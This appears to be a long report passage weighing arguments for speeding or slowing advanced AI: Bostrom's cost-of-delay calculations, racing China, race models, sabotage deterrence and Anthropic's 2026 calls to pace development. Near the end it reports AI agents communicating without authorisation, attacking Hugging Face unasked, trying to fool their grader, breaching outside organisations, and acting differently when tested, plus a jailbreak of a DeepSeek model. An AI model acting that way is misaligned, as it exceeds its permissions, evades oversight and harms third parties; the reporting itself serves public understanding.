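The length of the wait also depends on other assumptions. If the starting risk is 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the basic wait is 9.4 years. It rises to 11.3 years if people care 3 per cent less about each further year into the future. It falls to 6.7 years if life after superintelligence is also twice as good, and goes back up to 8.4 if people are also moderately averse to gambling with their lives. When safety research makes no progress, the same adjustments change the answer from launching at once to never launching,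 and back again.

One of Bostrom's simplifications matters more than he lets on. He spreads the remaining 40 years evenly, so that 2.5 per cent of people die each year. But 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.76 per cent of the world's population a year, because most people are not old. A short delay therefore costs less than a third of what his model charges for it. With 0.76 per cent in the rule, the 19 per cent in the table's second row becomes 6 per cent, and a society starting at 20 per cent would wait about a decade instead of eight months. (This is rough, since today's population will die faster as it ages.)

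His practical advice depends less on that number. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can test the real system and use it to help them. He therefore favours hurrying towards AGI, then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it fully, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also lists many ways a pause could backfire. For example, it might come too early and discredit later pauses, or exempt the military and push the work there. He says no particular policy follows from his analysis.

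### What a year of delay has to achieve

The following calculation is this report's own, not Jones's or Bostrom's, and is deliberately crude. Suppose that AI would prevent half of the world's deaths. At Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, so a one-year delay would result in 31 million deaths that AI could have prevented. Extinction would kill everyone alive, about 8.2 billion people according to the United Nations' figure for 2024.

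31 million ÷ 8.2 billion = 0.38 per cent

A year's delay therefore saves more existing lives than it loses if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.38 percentage points, or about 1 in 265. Cutting the risk from 10 per cent to 9 would save an expected 82 million lives and lose 31 million. If the risk was only 0.3 per cent, a year's delay would lose more lives than it saved, even if it removed the risk entirely.

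The calculation counts every life equally. If AI gave the people it saved only ten more years each, while the average person has forty to lose, the break-even would fall to about 0.1 points. But if AI cured ageing, everyone would stand to gain the same long life, and the break-even would return to 0.38.

Counting future people makes the reduction in extinction risk needed to justify a delay much smaller still. Roughly 130 million babies are born each year. If humanity would otherwise last another thousand years at that rate, extinction would prevent 130 billion lives as well as ending 8.2 billion, and a year's delay would need to cut the risk by only about 1 in 4,500. If humanity would otherwise last a million years, the figure is about 1 in 4 million. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that, if future people count, very long delays could be justified if they made extinction less likely.

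Readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong criticised Bostrom for leaving out future people. One said that ordinary people care a great deal about the future of humanity, and that the answer is trivial once you ignore that future and assume only AI can bring immortality. Another doubted that people care so much, pointing to falling birth rates and weak action on climate change. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse the existing-people view all things considered, but that it could be one perspective among several. That is reasonable for a philosophy paper, but anyone who quotes the 97 per cent figure in a policy debate ought to mention that it gives no weight to human extinction beyond the deaths of people now alive.

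Concern for future people doesn't always favour waiting, because delay leaves other dangers in place. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the risk of launching AI against the risks it might remove, and finds that accepting a risk of a few per cent could easily be rational for humanity. If pandemics and nuclear war carried a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of extinction, and AI would eliminate it, a year's delay would reduce the overall risk only if it lowered AI's own risk by more than about 0.1 percentage points.

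The harder problem is that nobody knows how much a year of research improves safety. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, makes this the central unknown in a model of a single laboratory. The laboratory first puts all its computing power into safety, then follows the development path it would have followed anyway. Because its computing power quadruples every year, a laboratory that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its chips to keep the original pace, instead of half, and can use the rest for safety research.

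Gan takes his numbers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that puts the chance of catastrophe at 75 per cent if AI is developed at full speed. One version of his policy delays development by at most a year and lowers the risk to 8 per cent, while customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of AI services. The reduction of 67 percentage points is more than a hundred times the break-even above, although Gan defines catastrophe as permanent loss of control over AI, which might not kill everyone. But the risk estimates are forecasters' judgments, and the delay would bring no benefit if safety research turned out to be useless.

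### Who gets the benefits, and when

Bostrom accepts that even near-AGI systems would be unlikely to cut death rates quickly, since treatments need long clinical trials and then have to reach billions of people. Whether this weakens the case against delay depends on the kind of obstacle. If every drug takes ten years to reach patients, then discovering it a year later still means saving people a year later, so the wait doesn't reduce the harm from delay. But if hospitals and regulators can handle only so many new drugs at once, a year's pause in discovery may do little harm, because other drugs are already waiting.

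A pause at the frontier also wouldn't have to stop people from using existing models. One of the AI Futures Project's proposals, as Gan describes it, would devote all of a company's computing power to customers during the pause. And if Andreessen is right that regulation and poor infrastructure cause many of the biggest delays, someone who cares about cures should start with drug approval and power lines. The usual reply is that a stronger model could help with those too, for instance by designing better trials. It could, but it couldn't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years.

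Superintelligence may not be the only route to longer lives. One LessWrong reader complained that Bostrom tested many rates of safety progress but gave no probabilities for medical breakthroughs without superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify waiting longer. In the paper, he suggests that if people became confident of a 90 per cent fall in age-related decline within five years, it might make sense to launch AGI in fifty years.

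In the manifesto, Andreessen also addresses who gets the gains. He cites William Nordhaus's finding that the creators of a technology keep about 2 per cent of the value it creates, with the rest going to everyone else. He adds that comparative advantage, the principle that even the best producer gains by buying from others, will keep people employed. Nordhaus's figure is a good reason not to assume that AI companies will keep all the gains, but it is an average over past inventions, and a company whose system nobody could copy might keep more. Comparative advantage means that people will still have something to sell, but it doesn't guarantee them a living wage.

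Bostrom's calculation changes if the benefits are shared unequally. If only one person in ten got the 1,400-year life and the rest lived as long as they do now, average life expectancy would be 176 years, and launching at once would still beat never launching at any risk below 77 per cent. But nine people in ten would be taking that risk for no benefit. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want superintelligence sooner than other people do because they have less to lose, but this holds only if they will get the treatment.

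Some of his readers feared worse, that the powerful would use AI to dominate everyone else permanently. One reader replied that when machines do every job better, the economic reason for servitude disappears, and that what happens then probably depends on whether the rich are cruel or merely selfish. Nobody knows which they are, so this is a weak reason to take a risk on behalf of everyone, especially since they, unlike the heart patient, have not consented to it.

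### Will it come anyway?

In 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, all from the research group Epoch AI, founded the start-up Mechanize. Besiroglu said they wanted a fully automated economy "as fast as possible", according to Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud* (2025). Fortune reported that Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called him a traitor. The founders defend themselves partly by arguing that the technology will come anyway.

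This argument has some merit. Rival inventors often reach the same idea together, as Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray did when they submitted their telephone designs to the patent office on the same day. Many companies also want the money that automation makes. But people have held back useful technologies for decades, as with Andreessen's thousand unbuilt nuclear plants. His manifesto ends by quoting the physicist David Deutsch, who says that "the future is open, not predetermined".

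The claim is also hard to reconcile with the cost-of-delay argument. If nothing can slow AI down, then regulators aren't causing any deaths by trying. If they can slow it, the date is a choice, and people have to weigh the harm of a year's delay against what it achieves. The Mechanize founders could consistently say that the outcome is fixed and only its date is open, but that wouldn't settle what the date should be. The blogger thezvi, in *You Better Mechanize*, traces their confidence to other beliefs, chiefly that AGI is relatively far off and that its problems will be easy to solve, even in a hurry. He thinks both beliefs are wrong.

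A more modest version of this argument is harder to answer. A company or country that slows down alone may give up the benefits without making anyone safer, because its rivals will carry on. Whether this is true depends on what the rivals would do, and in American politics the rival people have in mind is China.

### What follows for China

A cure found in China is worth as much as one found in America, and Americans could use it too. The argument from benefits therefore gives no reason by itself to hold China back, and it gives some reason not to. Bostrom lists chip export restrictions among the policies that probably slow AI a little, whatever their purpose. If AI would avert half of all deaths, and the controls delayed that by one month worldwide, about 2.6 million more people would die. Andreessen's rule about "any deceleration" would cover these controls too. Their defenders can reply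 that they mostly change where chips are used, since a chip that Nvidia can't sell in Shenzhen may do just as much good in Texas.

The argument doesn't rule out slowing down together. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were level when dangerous systems were close, neither could safely pause alone, but both might suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that the biggest data centres were idle. One difficulty is that, in Jones's model, money means more to poorer people, so they should accept more danger to get it. With γ at 2 and a yearly risk of 1 per cent, a country with half of America's consumption per head would want to run the AI for about 11 years, compared with 4.5 for America. It would accept an 11 per cent chance of extinction, compared with America's 4 per cent, and people elsewhere would face that risk too.

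Andreessen's "We win, they lose" needs a separate premise, and something like it appears in his manifesto. He first writes that technology is "universalist" and that anyone with a cheap laptop can contribute. A few lines later he writes that a technologically strong America is "a force for good in a dangerous world", and that weak democracies lose to autocratic rivals, "making everyone worse off". The second passage doesn't follow from the first, though it may well be true. But an accelerationist who uses it to defend export controls has accepted that slowing AI down can sometimes be worth the lives lost to the delay.

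## Racing China to superintelligence for a decisive advantage

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* argues that it matters a great deal which country builds superintelligence first. OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner, and he responded by publishing the 165-page essay and starting an investment fund for AGI, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. The fund gives him a financial interest in persuading people, but his argument doesn't depend on that interest.

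Advocates of racing China argue that once AI systems can do AI research, a lead of months becomes a lead worth years, which is enough to decide which country has the stronger army and economy. They expect the Chinese Communist Party would use such power to make its rule permanent and coerce everybody else, so they conclude that the United States has to build superintelligence first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, quoted in Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), says that superintelligence "will be the United States' most important national defense project".

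The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, soon took a similar position. Its 2024 annual report recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Katzke and Futerman, *The Manhattan Trap*, 2024). The Commission asked for AGI, although the strategic argument depends mostly on what AGI would go on to build.

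### How months could become years

Part of AI progress comes from better algorithms, which get more out of the same chips. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner estimates that this gain is about threefold a year, or 100,000-fold over a decade. He expected AI companies to have enough chips by 2027 to run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers, compared with the few hundred at a leading laboratory when he wrote. He treats this as a million times more research effort but assumes it would make progress only ten times faster. On those figures, a developer that automates its research six months before its rival makes five years of progress, at the old rate, in those six months.

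He thinks the most important obstacle is that researchers need chips to test their ideas, and 100 million automated researchers would have to share the same chips. He argues that they would waste less computing time, because they could spend the equivalent of centuries of human time checking their code before running anything, and could try most ideas on small models first. He also accepts that the last tenth of a researcher's job may be hard to automate, and guesses that this would cause a delay of a couple of years. Ideas do get harder to find as a field matures, but he thinks it would be a strange coincidence if they got harder at exactly the rate needed to cancel out a million-fold increase in effort.

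The best counterargument he has heard comes from his friend James Bradbury, who asks why, if extra researchers would speed up progress so much, the tens of thousands of academics already working on machine learning contribute so little to progress at the leading laboratories. One possible answer is that academics lack chips, in which case automated researchers might soon run short of them too.

A large lead in ability may also be temporary. The rival in this example is still only six months behind, so if it automates its own research and makes the same discoveries, it reaches each level of ability six months after the leader. The difference in ability is enormous while progress is fast, but shrinks when progress slows. To dominate permanently, the leader has to use its advantage during those months or find a way to stop the rival from following. Amadori and colleagues describe this as part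 of the doctrine, in which the winner could forcibly stop all other AI programmes through threats or military action.

### What the lead would buy

Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to illustrate how decisive a lead in superintelligence could be in a war. In "The Free World Must Prevail," a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he writes that Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and months to dig in, but the American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could produce as large a gap, because AI scientists would do decades of military research in that time and robot factories would then mass-produce the weapons.

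But unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons, and a country that can still destroy several American cities has not lost in the way Iraq did. Aschenbrenner must therefore also claim that superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. He suggests that better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage them, and factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. He thinks that if progress is fast enough, a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, perhaps through hacking alone.

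Nobody can test these claims yet. According to Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such attacks and would be hard even for a superintelligence to overcome. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) object more generally to the idea of a decisive strategic advantage. If AI ability came in numbered levels, a country at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15, but not necessarily one at level 29. The racing argument therefore works only if a lead of one level is enough to dominate or the leader is many levels ahead. A rival can shorten a lead by stealing the leader's model, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say AI companies could not keep out a determined state.

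Aschenbrenner agrees about theft, which is one reason he thinks China can compete. Unless American laboratories improved their security, he argued, China could steal their algorithms. He also expected China to make good enough chips on older equipment and to build power stations faster than America could. In the decade before he wrote, China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total.

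He mainly fears that a Chinese victory would be permanent. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and police who might refuse an order, but a robot army would never refuse, and AI systems could watch every citizen for signs of dissent. He admits that he does not know what the Chinese leadership intends, but he points to the camps in Xinjiang, the end of Hong Kong's freedoms and the threats to Taiwan. He says he believes in freedom because he doesn't know what the right values are, and a free society can correct its mistakes.

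He therefore recommends that laboratories lock down their secrets, build their data centres in America and work with the military, and that Washington keep the export controls on chips. Once China can see that it has lost, he says, the United States should offer it a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for accepting American rules on dangerous AI.

### A model of the race

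Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman set out a simple model of such a race in *Racing to the precipice* (2016). Each team has some ability at building AI, which chance determines, and chooses how much safety to aim for, from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down:

speed = ability − safety

The fastest team launches its AI, and the safety level it chose is the probability of avoiding a disaster. A safety level of 0.7, for example, means a 30 per cent chance of a disaster that ruins everyone. If there is a disaster, every team gets a payoff of 0. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and a losing team gets 1 minus its *enmity* towards the winner. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

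Suppose two teams know each other's ability and the leader is ahead by 0.8. If enmity is 1, the trailing team gains nothing by losing safely, so it would cut its safety almost to zero to get in front. The leader can set its safety level at 0.8 and still stay ahead, which leaves a 20 per cent risk of disaster. If it leads by only 0.1, it can set its safety level no higher than 0.1, and the risk is 90 per cent.

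With less enmity, the trailing team has something to lose by overtaking. To do so it must be less safe than the leader by at least the size of the lead, so it overtakes only if

leader's safety − lead > (1 − enmity) × leader's safety

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to lead ÷ enmity (capped at 1) without being overtaken. The table gives the resulting risk of disaster.

| Size of the lead | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.2 |
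|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 50% |

More surprisingly, information makes the race more dangerous. Suppose that ability can fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and that enmity is 1. If neither team knows its own ability or its rival's, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the risk is 50 per cent. If both teams know both abilities, the average risk rises to 67 per cent, because teams that know they are close in ability take more risks. More competitors also increase the danger. With five teams instead of two, none of them knowing any team's ability, the risk is 80 per cent.

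The left-hand column supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a two-year lead would leave room for caution and a two-month lead would not. But in the two-team case, the trailing team's enmity limits how cautious the leader can be. If America is ahead, its safety depends on how much China dreads an American victory, so a slogan like "We win, they lose" makes the race more dangerous for Americans too. A promise of noninterference would make the race safer if China believed it.

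The model doesn't show whether racing is a good idea, because it fixes each team's ability in advance and doesn't let any team stay out of the race. If an American crash programme led China to start one of its own, the lead might stay the same while the enmity between the two countries increased. The model also omits the possibility of war.

### A prize worth attacking

Katzke and Futerman accept the racers' premises but argue that they make racing a mistake. The racers assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power. They also assume that governments understand this and put their own survival first, since otherwise nobody would be racing. A Chinese government that understood the stakes would therefore see a nearly finished American project as a threat to its existence. It could then decide that a limited attack on American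 data centres, with cyberweapons or conventional missiles, was less dangerous than waiting.

Katzke and Futerman see three ways the United States could escape this danger. China might not have noticed what was at stake, but then there would be no race. America might hide its progress, but that is unlikely because the project would need enormous data centres and a great deal of electricity. Or China might think it had a good chance of winning, but then the race would be so close that either side could lose by being careful. Better security doesn't solve the problem either. If Chinese spies can steal the research, America loses its lead, and if they can't, China has more reason to attack.

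Aschenbrenner concedes much of this in a footnote to *Situational Awareness*, which says that countries will have "a big incentive to try to disable the enemy superintelligence clusters". He hopes that offering a deal will prevent such attacks. But China's incentive to attack is strongest just before America has clearly won, and America, which would be promising noninterference as part of the deal, would soon be strong enough to break that promise.

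Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the countries that were falling behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. The result shows what the players found plausible, but leaders with real cities to lose may behave differently. Rendall and colleagues give some reasons to expect more restraint. Political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, and it is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear-armed rival over what looks like a computer company's ordinary business. But they also point out that the United States risked nuclear war over the Soviet missiles in Cuba. Most of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, so an AI race would add to the danger of a war there.

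This argument in *The Manhattan Trap* is weaker than it looks, because belief comes in degrees. A government could believe in superintelligence enough to spend $100 billion on it but not enough to bomb Virginia, so there could be a race without a war. But the belief would grow as the evidence improved, and the evidence would be strongest when the leader was close to finishing.

### Who would control the winner's AI

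The second danger Katzke and Futerman describe is that the winner loses control of the AI it has built. They don't estimate how likely this is, but they argue that the assumptions behind the race make it worse and more likely. It would be worse because an AI that could defeat any army could defeat the army of the country that built it. It would be more likely because a decisive advantage requires extremely fast progress, since other countries could keep up with slow progress. Fast progress would give researchers less time to discover that their methods of control had stopped working.

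Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that racing wastes safety research. Much of that research tests models for dangerous abilities or hidden aims. A test that finds a problem is useful only if the developer can then stop, and a developer in a race often can't. Researchers also have half as long to study each generation of models if development goes twice as fast.

Supporters of racing can reply with Bostrom's point that safety research goes faster once there are powerful models to work with. This has some merit, and it is one of the main arguments for keeping a lead and using the extra time for precautions. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five kinds of catastrophe, and making AI obey its owners addresses only one of them. It wouldn't stop a preventive war, for instance, or an owner who wanted to rule the world.

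An American company, project leader or branch of the security services that controlled the superintelligence would have the same advantage over other Americans that the United States had over China. Katzke and Futerman think a coup would become much easier, and that a project built quickly and in secret would leave little room for democratic control. This objection is awkward for Aschenbrenner, who defends freedom on the grounds that nobody should be able to impose a single set of values. He hopes Americans will rely on "the wisdom of the Framers". The Framers of the Constitution relied on dividing power between people who could check one another, and a robot army that obeys one person makes that harder. Rapid change would make it harder still. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects institutions to have no time for extended deliberation or slow trial and error.

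Rendall and colleagues combine these objections into a "triple risk". By racing, the United States could lose to China, start a war, or lose control of its AI. The first risk usually gets too little attention. If losing would be as terrible as Aschenbrenner says, the United States would be taking a serious gamble by starting a race that China might not otherwise have entered, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that China had entered one by October 2026. Aschenbrenner also assumes that Washington would use its power after an American victory to set up a safety regime, but Rendall and colleagues think the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would do what people want.

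### Sabotage instead of speed

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a different way to keep a rival from dominating. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that a country that fears a rival's AI project can damage that project more easily than outrun it. The country could begin with covert sabotage, go on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. If every major power knows the others would do this, none will make a bid for superintelligence. They called the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

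The proposal uses the threat of attack, which Katzke and Futerman treat as a reason not to race, to prevent races. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, it recalls the slogan "Better dead than Red" and warns that officials might otherwise tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind. In the terms of *Racing to the precipice*, those officials would have an enmity close to 1.

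Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would work. Data centres are easy to find, but AI progress also comes from better algorithms and faster chips, which bombing data centres would not stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore expect sabotage to slow AI for a while at most. They also doubt that cyberattacks could do enough damage to a well-defended project, particularly one that uses AI to fix its weaknesses. If covert methods fail, only missiles are left, and a country might fire them at a data centre because it had wrongly guessed what was inside.

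Deterrence also requires both sides to know which actions would trigger a response. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but companies improve their AI models every few months, and no single improvement clearly marks the start of a bid for dominance. The threat also doesn't work on a government that doesn't believe its rival would risk war over software. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still don't reject deterrence, because a race could lead to nuclear war too, and they can't tell which is more likely to cause one. They think deterrence might provide extra time in an emergency.

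### Whether restraint can last

Advocates of racing have two main replies. The first is that if one side holds back, the other benefits. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example. Suppose that the United States could build superintelligence now, with a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one and then either lose control of it or dominate America. A government that thinks loss of control and Chinese domination are equally bad should go ahead, because the risk of building is 10 per cent and the risk of holding back is 20 per cent.

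The answer changes easily, however. If American restraint made China more cautious, and cut the 20 per cent to anything below 10, America should wait. It should also wait if it thought Chinese domination was only a third as bad as losing control of AI. Assuming that China would have the same 90 per cent chance of keeping control, the danger of holding back would then be equivalent to an 8 per cent chance of the worst outcome:

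20% × (10% + 90% × ⅓) = 8%

The disagreement is partly about how China would respond and partly about whether living under Chinese power would be as bad as everyone dying.

The second reply is that nobody could enforce an agreement. Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a treaty "fanciful". He argues that the arms control deals of the 1980s worked because both sides kept thousands of warheads, so cheating by building a few more gained a side very little. But cheating on an AI treaty could bring total victory if a lead of a few months is enough to win. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced.

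Katzke and Futerman believe that the game is a trust dilemma. In a trust dilemma, a country that expects its rival to hold back prefers to hold back too, because it doesn't want to face the dangers of superintelligence even alone. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2, and the one it leaves behind gets 0. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is better as long as

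10 × *p* > 2 × *p* + 1 × (1 − *p*)

which is true whenever *p* is more than about 11 per cent. Inspections could be very unreliable and still provide that much confidence. But the result depends on the 2, which says that winning the race alone is nearly as bad as a race between both. If it were worth 9, a country would need to be more than 50 per cent confident, and if it were worth 10 or more, no inspection could be good enough.

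Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are less optimistic about the payoffs. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and being left behind 0. To account for the dangers, they then lower mutual racing to 1 and racing alone to 3. Racing is now no better than restraint if the rival holds back, but it is still better if the rival races, so even slight doubt about the rival is a reason to race. They say that only the order of the numbers matters. Their conclusion rests mainly on the claim that no country is certain to race and that what one country does affects the other, so a government that announces a race may cause the one it feared.

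Verifying an agreement is partly a technical problem. Katzke and Futerman accept that controlling AI in general would be nearly impossible, because civilian and military uses look so alike. But they think a superintelligence project would stand out, since it would need the world's largest data centres, which satellites can see. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and devices built into the chips could add to the evidence. The two acknowledge that detection would become harder if developers learned to spread the work across many sites or do it with far fewer chips.

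Aschenbrenner's account of how superintelligence would arrive also suggests that an agreement would be hard to verify. His automated researchers would run on the same kind of chips that companies use to serve their customers. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but it can't show whether the machines inside are answering customers' questions or designing the next model. An agreement would need inspectors, or monitors on the chips, and each side would worry about what else these might reveal. In the race model, two projects might also become less careful if inspectors revealed that they were level but did nothing to stop them.

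### What the evidence supports by late 2026

The evidence is strongest for the first step of the argument. AI systems now do a good deal of the engineering involved in building AI. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that the early stages of a feedback loop are arguably already visible, because AI coding agents have become crucial to this work.

This is still some way from a decade of progress in a year. Aschenbrenner describes a researcher's job as reading the literature, thinking of questions, running experiments and interpreting the results, and writing code is only part of that. Without full automation, he says, people would remain a major bottleneck and the overall gain in speed would be relatively small. One would expect heavy use of coding agents shortly before research became automatic, but also if AI remained a very good tool for human researchers.

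It is also what one would expect if every developer were speeding up together. Faster progress doesn't by itself widen the gap between two countries, particularly when the follower can buy, copy or steal the leader's tools. The racing argument requires automated research to help the leader much more than the follower, which remains a conjecture. The comparison with Iraq depends on another conjecture, that a superintelligence could find and disable a nuclear arsenal.

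There is more evidence on whether developers can control what they build, and it isn't reassuring. Rendall and colleagues cite cases in which AI systems knowingly broke rules meant to constrain them, including one in 2026 when OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. They add that the most capable models can often tell when they are being tested, and sometimes behave differently as a result. Advocates of racing assume that whoever builds a superintelligence will control it. This evidence doesn't show that a superintelligence would escape, but developers can't yet count on controlling even the systems they have.

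In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds Aschenbrenner's predictions about computing and energy more convincing than those about politics, and notes that commercial deals and looser export controls are at odds with the security response Aschenbrenner expected. The US government has talked about a race while allowing Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the United States has not consistently been racing.

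## Speed for the sake of safety: keeping a lead and building defences first

Some people who fear AI also want it to move fast. Some of them want careful developers to stay far enough ahead of careless ones to have time for precautions. Others think a pause now would only cause a more sudden jump later. Still others want to speed up the technologies that protect people before the ones that threaten them. The most prominent of these advocates, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, argues for staying ahead. In 2026 he also became the most prominent advocate of slowing down.

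### A lead as time in hand

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei wrote that the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023". Semafor summarised the essay as arguing that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies, yet carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. These goals conflict unless something slows the autocracies, and Amodei relies on export controls to do that. If China can't get enough chips, democracies gain time to build AI more carefully without falling behind.

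A lead can grow in two ways, however, and only one of them adds time. Suppose that American companies could build a dangerous system in 30 months and Chinese companies in 36. America could then hold its system back for six months to make it safer. The table shows what happens if America speeds up by a year, or if chip controls slow China by a year. (All the dates are invented.)

| | America could build it | China could build it | Time America can spend | America must launch by |
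|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | Month 30 | Month 36 | 6 months | Month 36 |
| America speeds up | Month 18 | Month 36 | 18 months | Month 36 |
| Controls slow China | Month 30 | Month 48 | 18 months | Month 48 |

Speeding up triples the lead time America can use, but the world still has only 36 months to prepare, whereas slowing China adds a year. Speeding up does let researchers study the real system for the last 18 of those months, which is also why Bostrom favours hurrying towards AGI and pausing once it arrives. However, nothing forces America to wait once it has the system. Wanting a lead is therefore a strong reason for export controls but a rather weak one for faster American development, so Amodei could later call for slower development at home without changing his mind about China.

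### Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026, estimated that American models were at least several months ahead of China's. It argued that the United States might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if Washington closed the loopholes in its chip controls and stopped Chinese companies from distilling American models. In the paper's good scenario for 2028, China can't match a new American model until 2029 or 2030, and democracies use the interval to set rules for AI. In its bad scenario, Chinese models trail by only a few months, China's army and security services use them widely, and cheap Chinese AI spreads through poorer countries.

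Anthropic dislikes the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good, whereas Anthropic expects the contest to continue. Its safety argument is that if the contest is close, companies in both countries would feel more pressure to release models quickly and skip precautions, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. The model in *Racing to the precipice* gives a similar result.

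Anthropic also thinks Chinese developers are less careful. As of 2025, only 3 of the 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results. When the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, used a common jailbreaking technique to get round a DeepSeek model's refusals, the model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. If a model's weights are open, users can also remove its safeguards. These figures are good evidence that Chinese companies do less to prevent misuse, but weaker evidence about loss of control, because the incidents that most alarmed Amodei later that year happened at American companies.

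The paper doesn't describe American companies using their lead to be more cautious. In its good scenario the lead is still growing in 2028, whereas it would shrink if companies were slowing down to take more care. Its recommendations cover chips, distillation and the export of American AI, but don't include greater caution by American companies.

Amodei began to fill the gap in June with *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Until then Anthropic had mainly supported transparency laws, which make developers disclose their safety procedures. He proposed regulating the most powerful models more like airliners. Qualified outsiders would test each one for dangers involving cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and the government could block a model that failed. This would limit which models companies could release, but not how fast they could build them.

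### The summer of 2026

In July OpenAI was testing about 1,200 AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, on cybersecurity problems. OpenAI meant them to work in isolation, but according to La Tercera's *Dario Amodei pide bajar la velocidad de la IA*, they found an unauthorised way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had asked them to. The agents also looked for ways to fool the program that was grading them, and some ran experiments that harmed their own chances to help the group. At the end of July Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's Claude models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests.

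An open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* also appeared in July. Amodei (2026) adopted the phrase in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which linked to the letter's website. He gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. First, he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, the Hugging Face attack had done little damage, but he feared what a more capable swarm with the same faults could do. Within 6 to 12 months, he wrote, such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

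Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time could not deceive people or attack computers well enough to be worth studying. He compared studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He says today's models are a "gold mine of insight" and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

The cost-of-delay argument depends on how much a year of safety research achieves. Amodei's answer is very little in 2023 and a great deal in 2026. He is well placed to judge, but his answer is a judgment rather than a measurement. It also implies that Anthropic was right not to slow down earlier, which is convenient for the company.

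### The plan and its reception

Amodei's plan begins with evaluators from outside organisations, such as the testing group METR, working inside each frontier company with nearly the same access as employees. They would check whether the company followed its own safety rules, and Anthropic has committed to letting them in. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. They would need the government's help, because competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law. Agreements with China would come last. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the possibilities, from a ban on AI help with biological weapons, through tests of powerful models before release, to a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Amodei thinks a full global pause is unlikely because it would be extremely hard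 to verify.

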